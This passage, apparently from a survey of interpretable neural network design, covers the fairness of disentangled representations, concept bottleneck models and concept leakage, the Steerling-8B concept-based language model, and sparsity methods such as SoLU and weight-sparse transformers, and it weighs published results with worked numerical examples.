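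A classifier can be unfair even if the two factors are independent and it predicts as well as the image allows. Suppose a blurred image shows a dark patch if a digit is thick, leans right or both, and all four combinations of thickness and slant are equally common. A digit with a patch is thick with a probability of 2/3, and a digit without one is always thin. A classifier that calls digits thick with these probabilities does so for two thirds of right-leaning digits, which always show a patch, but for only one third of left-leaning digits, half of which do. Locatello and colleagues prove the general result and caution that there may be no representation that helps in such cases, because the image has lost the information. If the image does reveal both factors, a disentangled representation lets the classifier use the thickness code and ignore the slant code.

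They tested this on the 12,600 VAEs from the earlier study, using each pair of factors in turn as target and sensitive factor. Unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets. Models with higher disentanglement scores were consistently fairer, except when disentanglement was measured by Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score. That exception is hard to reconcile with the argument for fairness, which relies on modular codes. DCI disentanglement had the strongest correlation with fairness, possibly because it is based on which codes a set of decision trees relies on, and the classifiers in this test were also built from decision trees.

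Accuracy may be a confounder, because classifiers were also more accurate on the more disentangled representations. To adjust for it, Locatello and colleagues subtracted from each model's scores the average scores of the five models closest to it in accuracy. Most correlations weakened but remained. But four of the six scores, including DCI disentanglement, no longer predicted fairness on SmallNORB, and three no longer did on 3DShapes. The most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2% of trials, and choosing it requires no knowledge of the sensitive factor.

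These results support a modest benefit, but only for independent factors in images of simple objects. People's sensitive properties are often correlated with the outcome a classifier predicts. Träuble and colleagues found that codes learned from correlated data tend to reflect the correlations. A code for the target could therefore also carry information about the sensitive property.

### Can people understand the features?

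Disentanglement scores compare codes with the factors that a dataset's designer recorded, so they measure human understanding only indirectly. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues named interpretability as a promising benefit to investigate but did not test it. Montero and colleagues assume that disentanglement makes codes easier to interpret. In a direct test, people would see how an image changes as one code varies, name the change, and then predict the code's effect on a different image. Repeating the test with entangled codes would show how much disentanglement contributes.

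A code that matches a factor exactly may still be hard to read if the differences between the factor's values are too small to see. For their puzzles, van Steenkiste and colleagues reduced the six sizes in dSprites to three and the 32 positions along each axis to four, so that people could tell them apart.

The missing squares suggest that predicting a code's effect would be a harder test than naming the code. Someone who watches the shape code turn ellipses into squares on the left of the image will probably call it "shape" and expect the same change on the right. With the decoder that Montero and colleagues trained on the true factors, that prediction would be wrong even though the name would be correct.

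## What do concept labels or sparsity add to a design?

InfoGAN and interpretable CNNs learn their features without concept labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature means. A designer who knows in advance which concepts matter can label them in the training data and reserve a unit for each. These labels supply information that unlabelled images lack, but they take work to collect, and a unit that predicts its label well can still carry other information. A designer can also impose sparsity, which needs no labels, by limiting how many units can be active at once or how many connections each unit has, in the hope that each unit will represent one concept.

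### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and computes its answer from those predictions alone. One part, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and another, f, turns the scores into the answer f(g(x)). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They convert an ordinary network by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that compares each neuron's output with its concept's label. The model needs these labels only during training.

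Suppose that a model separates crows from European blackbirds with two concepts, black wings and a yellow bill, and that f computes

crow = 2 · (black wings) − 2 · (yellow bill),
blackbird = (black wings) + 2 · (yellow bill).

In a photograph of a crow, evening light makes the bill look yellowish, and g gives scores of 0.9 for black wings and 0.6 for a yellow bill. The crow's total is 0.6 and the blackbird's is 2.1, so the model predicts "blackbird". A birdwatcher who reads the concept scores can see that the bill score is wrong. If she sets it to 0, the totals become 1.8 for the crow and 0.9 for the blackbird, and the prediction changes to "crow".

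Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. The joint version trains both parts on the sum of the answer's loss and λ times the concept loss. They tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also used the CUB bird photographs that Zhang and colleagues used, which have labels for 200 species and 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray error is the root mean squared error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

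| Model | X-ray error | Species error (%) | Bird concept error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary network, also trained to predict concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 | – |

The concept error of the ordinary network is the error of linear classifiers that predict the concepts from its layers after training. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck raised the error by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The best bird classifier used the labels but had no bottleneck. Labels can therefore improve accuracy without a bottleneck, but the bottleneck lets a person change the answer by changing a concept.

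Koh and colleagues simulated expert corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when all ten were correct, since its f had learned from true values. Corrections also helped on birds, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic. They gave all birds of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so each "true" value depends on the species that the model has to predict. The simulated expert also never makes a mistake. Because the labels are shared, g can also score well on wing colour by recognising a bird's species from its bill and inferring the colour of its wings.

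A further test used birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species appeared against one randomly chosen kind of place in the training images and a different kind in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds during training, and the background is less useful for predicting the attribute than for predicting the species.

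### Turning the axes towards concepts

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), by Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin, uses concept labels without requiring the network's answer to depend only on the labelled concepts. Whitening rescales and mixes a layer's outputs so that every unit has the same variance and no two units are correlated. The outputs keep both properties under any rotation. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which rotation to use, so the method uses the labels to choose the one in which example images of each concept activate that concept's own axis most strongly.

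The module replaces a batch-normalisation layer, a standard component that only rescales each unit, and accuracy stayed about the same. The images that most activated an axis also matched its assigned concept. But the classifier can also use the remaining axes, which have no names. Real concepts are also often correlated. If black wings and black bills tend to occur together, two uncorrelated axes cannot both match them exactly.

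### When a concept score carries something else

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that the concept's name does not cover. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, and a network gives crows a score of 0.95 for black wings and ravens 0.85. Both scores round to the correct value of 1, so concept accuracy is perfect, but f can separate the two species by checking whether the score exceeds 0.9. If the species are equally common, the score carries one bit of information about the species, while the true concept carries none. A person who reads the score as "black wings" would misunderstand the decision, and if they corrected both scores to 1, f could no longer separate the species.

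Joint training rewards such differences, because the loss for the final answer also shapes the concept scores. Koh and colleagues did not set out to measure leakage, but two of their results are consistent with it. In one, they gave the concept loss a very low weight on the X-rays (λ = 0.01), and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The scores evidently represented something other than their labels, which could be a distorted version of the concept or extra information.

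The joint bird model passed raw scores, which have no upper limit, to f. When Koh and colleagues converted them to probabilities first, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better. They suspected that the conversion made training harder. Leakage through the raw scores is another possible explanation, since scores of 3 and 8 are easy to tell apart, while the corresponding probabilities, 0.953 and 0.9997, are close together.

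*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the direction of prediction. An ordinary concept bottleneck requires that the concept be predictable from its unit, but the unit can hold other information too. The paper's "minimal" version predicts the unit's value from the concept. Crows and ravens both have the label 1, so the predicted value is the same for both, and any difference between 0.95 and 0.85 counts as an error. According to *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (2023), making the scores discrete also helps, as does discouraging different concepts from drawing on the same part of the input.

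### Room for what the labels miss

One cause of leakage is an incomplete list of concepts. If no concept distinguishes crows from ravens, the network can tell them apart only by encoding the difference in the values of other concepts. A residual, an extra set of unlabelled features that goes straight to the final classifier, can carry this information instead. Koh and colleagues considered adding one but warned that it might duplicate the concepts, which would prevent anyone from changing a single concept cleanly.

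In the earlier crow example, suppose that half of the bill's influence on each total comes from its concept score and the other half from a copy in the residual. The totals are still 0.6 for crow and 2.1 for blackbird. When the birdwatcher sets the concept score to 0, the copy remains, so the totals become 1.2 and 1.5, and the model still misclassifies the crow as a blackbird.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this concept-residual overlap and found a significant amount of it in standard models on five datasets, including the birds and the knee X-rays. To reduce it, they train the residual to have as little mutual information with the concepts as possible, whereas InfoGAN maximises the mutual information between its code and the image. They report that the classifier then relied on the concepts again and responded properly to corrections,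 with no loss of accuracy. This training penalty does not require the residual to be readable, and it limits which features the residual can record plainly. For example, if large birds tend to have yellow bills, a residual that simply recorded size would share information with the bill concept.

Another approach examines the filters below the concept layer, because a correct score for black wings may not come from the wings. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) divides a bottleneck model's filters into groups, much as the compositional CNN of Shen and colleagues did without concept labels. It scores the groups on coherence, meaning whether the filters in a group serve the same concept, and on whether each concept keeps its filters in one group. These properties resemble modularity and compactness. On the bird photographs, eight groups scored 0.940 for coherence but only 0.511 for keeping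 concepts together, for a combined score of 0.693. With 64 groups the combined score fell to 0.383, because small groups are easily coherent but split a concept's filters between them. The result depends heavily on the number of groups, which the designer has to choose, although the exact values are uncertain because each setting had a single training run.

### Steerling-8B: a language model built around concepts

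The company Guide Labs has applied concept labels and a residual to a language model with about eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the model, Steerling-8B, which writes text by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words) one block at a time. Just before the output, a concept module splits the network's internal vector **h** into three parts:

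**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**.

Here **k** is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, **u** is the same kind of sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and **ε** is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each possible token's score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts, and the contribution from **k** can be divided further by concept.

No suitable library of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues used a language model to generate about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. They clustered the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the whole training text. Each label applies to a passage rather than a particular token, so the training loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage, 1 − Π(1 − p_t), where p_t is the concept's probability at token t. If three tokens have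 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability for the passage is 0.64.

People rated how well concept names fitted lists of characteristic words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. The library is therefore meaningful to people, but this test covered only the labels, not the features the model learned from them.

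Other losses train **u** to match what the named concepts do not capture and penalise correlation between **k** and **u**. To limit leakage, training replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, always at first and less often later. It also randomly drops **ε**, the unexplained remainder, which discourages the model from relying on it.

Madsen and colleagues stress that the decomposition is exact. It would be exact for any choice of concepts, however, because **ε** is defined as **h** − **k** − **u**. The three parts always add up to the original vector, so the module does not block any information when the model runs normally. Whether it explains a prediction depends on how large the parts are and whether the names are accurate. These are the makers' own measurements:

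| Measure | Steerling-8B | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.876 of 1 | It counts unnamed concepts too |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes | 3.77 of 5 | A language model gave the ratings |
| Error in predicting concept labels | 0.002 | Nearly all concepts are absent from any passage |

The contribution measure adds up absolute values, so parts that cancel each other still count in full. If the named concepts contribute 10 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts −9 and the remainder 1, the remainder accounts for half of the total of 2, but the measure attributes 95% to the concepts. The label error also needs a baseline, because if every passage had ten of 33,732 concepts, always guessing the average frequency would give an error of about 0.0027, close to Steerling's 0.002.

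Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size on standard benchmarks, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept module and concluded that the loss in performance from adding it does not grow with scale. The comparison is difficult at the smallest sizes, where the module makes up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

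Much less evidence comes from outside the company. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest public language model designed to be interpretable and redraws its architecture as a diagram. The diagram can help others reproduce the model, but it does not test the concepts. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) ran the model and replaced its predicted concept activations with chosen values. It also applied other interpretability methods to Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. According to its title, such methods "cannot correct language model errors" even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The study describes all the concepts as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues describe a general library that also covers law, philosophy and technology. Its negative conclusion is about correcting errors, so a concept's name could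 still be accurate. But correction is one of the main benefits that Madsen and colleagues claim for the design.

### Why sparsity should favour one meaning per unit

Sparsity can determine which axes to use if most concepts are absent from most inputs. For example, with two concepts and two units, an input containing only one concept activates one unit if each unit holds one concept, but activates both if the units are rotated by 45 degrees.

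| Concepts present | Separate units | Turned units |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Only the second | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

If the concepts rarely occur together, most inputs activate one of the separate units but two of the rotated ones, so rewarding sparsity, meaning few active units, favours the separate units. If the concepts always occur together, the same reward favours a single unit that merges them.

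*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) applies the same idea to networks with more concepts than units. It assumes that a layer's outputs are a linear mixture of N concepts, at most K of which are active at once. For suitable mixtures, compressed sensing theory then guarantees that one can recover the concepts from a number of units roughly proportional to K log(N/K). With 10,000 concepts and at most ten active at a time, this is about 69 units times a constant, far fewer than 10,000.

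That guarantee requires knowing which direction represents each concept, and nobody knows this for a real network. Sparse coding therefore has to learn the directions too. It alternates between finding the few directions that explain each output and adjusting the directions to fit better. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on the outputs of trained networks to look for directions of this kind.

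*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that linearity and sparsity do not guarantee that the learned directions are the intended concepts. More than one set of directions may reproduce a network's outputs accurately. Correlated or hierarchical concepts can be decomposed in several ways. For example, one method may find a single direction for "dog", and another may find one for each breed. Researchers can directly check whether the learned directions are the true ones only in artificial data, where they chose the true directions.

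### Making neurons compete

A designer can build sparsity into a network instead of searching for it afterwards. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this by changing the activation function in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(**x**) = **x** · softmax(**x**).

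With two neurons, inputs of (4, 0) become about (3.93, 0), while inputs of (2, 2) become (1, 1). A signal concentrated in one neuron passes almost unchanged, but a signal split equally between two loses half its strength. This favors networks that represent each feature with its own neuron.

*Softmax Linear Units* reports that, in randomised, blinded experiments, a substantially larger fraction of neurons seemed to respond to something people could describe, with little or no loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues also found evidence that the design makes some features easier to read by hiding others. It shrinks weak signals without removing them. For example, inputs of (4, 1) become about (3.81, 0.05), and later layers could amplify the 0.05. Someone who looked only at the strongly active neurons could therefore believe they understood the whole layer while missing features that the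 network needs.

### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also restricted the connections. If recognising a cat takes three connections and recognising a car takes three others, a neuron that responds to both needs all six, so a tight limit on connections discourages such mixtures. The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so the network can have more neurons without exceeding it, which reduces the need for concepts to share neurons.

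Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end of this reduction. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

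To find out how a model solves a problem, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which it has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit is a set of nodes (such as neurons) and the connections between them. A learned mask selects which nodes to keep. The others are frozen at their average activation, so they carry no information about the particular input. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

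On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on the training text. Removing a circuit's few nodes from an otherwise intact sparse model badly damaged the model's performance, so the model depended on them.

The factor of 16 may overstate the difference in readability. The search removes nodes and then counts every nonzero connection between those that remain. In a dense model, ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 connections, even if most barely matter. A sparse model is built to have far fewer connections between the same number of nodes. Gao and colleagues agree that removing connections directly would be better.

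### What the circuits contain

Three circuits that Gao and colleagues traced by hand give better evidence of readability, although the team chose circuits that looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Only some of these nodes kept a single meaning across all the training text.

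Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues saw that such an average must shrink as the text grows. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for one bracket among ten. They predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. The same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown failure is a harder test than finding a plausible name for a neuron, and few designs in this field have passed a similar test.

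In circuits for more complex tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also served other tasks. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they respond, so it isn't enough to know when they are active. To test this, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This generally harmed circuits less in models with more nonzero weights, so sparser models seem more readable when judged by circuit size but less readable when judged by this test. The circuits also did not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with varied values from other inputs instead of their averages.

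*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights, including those of a coding model from Gao and colleagues. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This is useful support for sparsity, because polysemantic units make readable connections hard to find.

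### The price of few connections

At a fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss on the training text. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. But Gao and colleagues could not yet scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep them readable. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from zeros scattered among them. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones.

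They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model to match an already trained dense model layer by layer, and also trained translations, called bridges, between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second feature, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.
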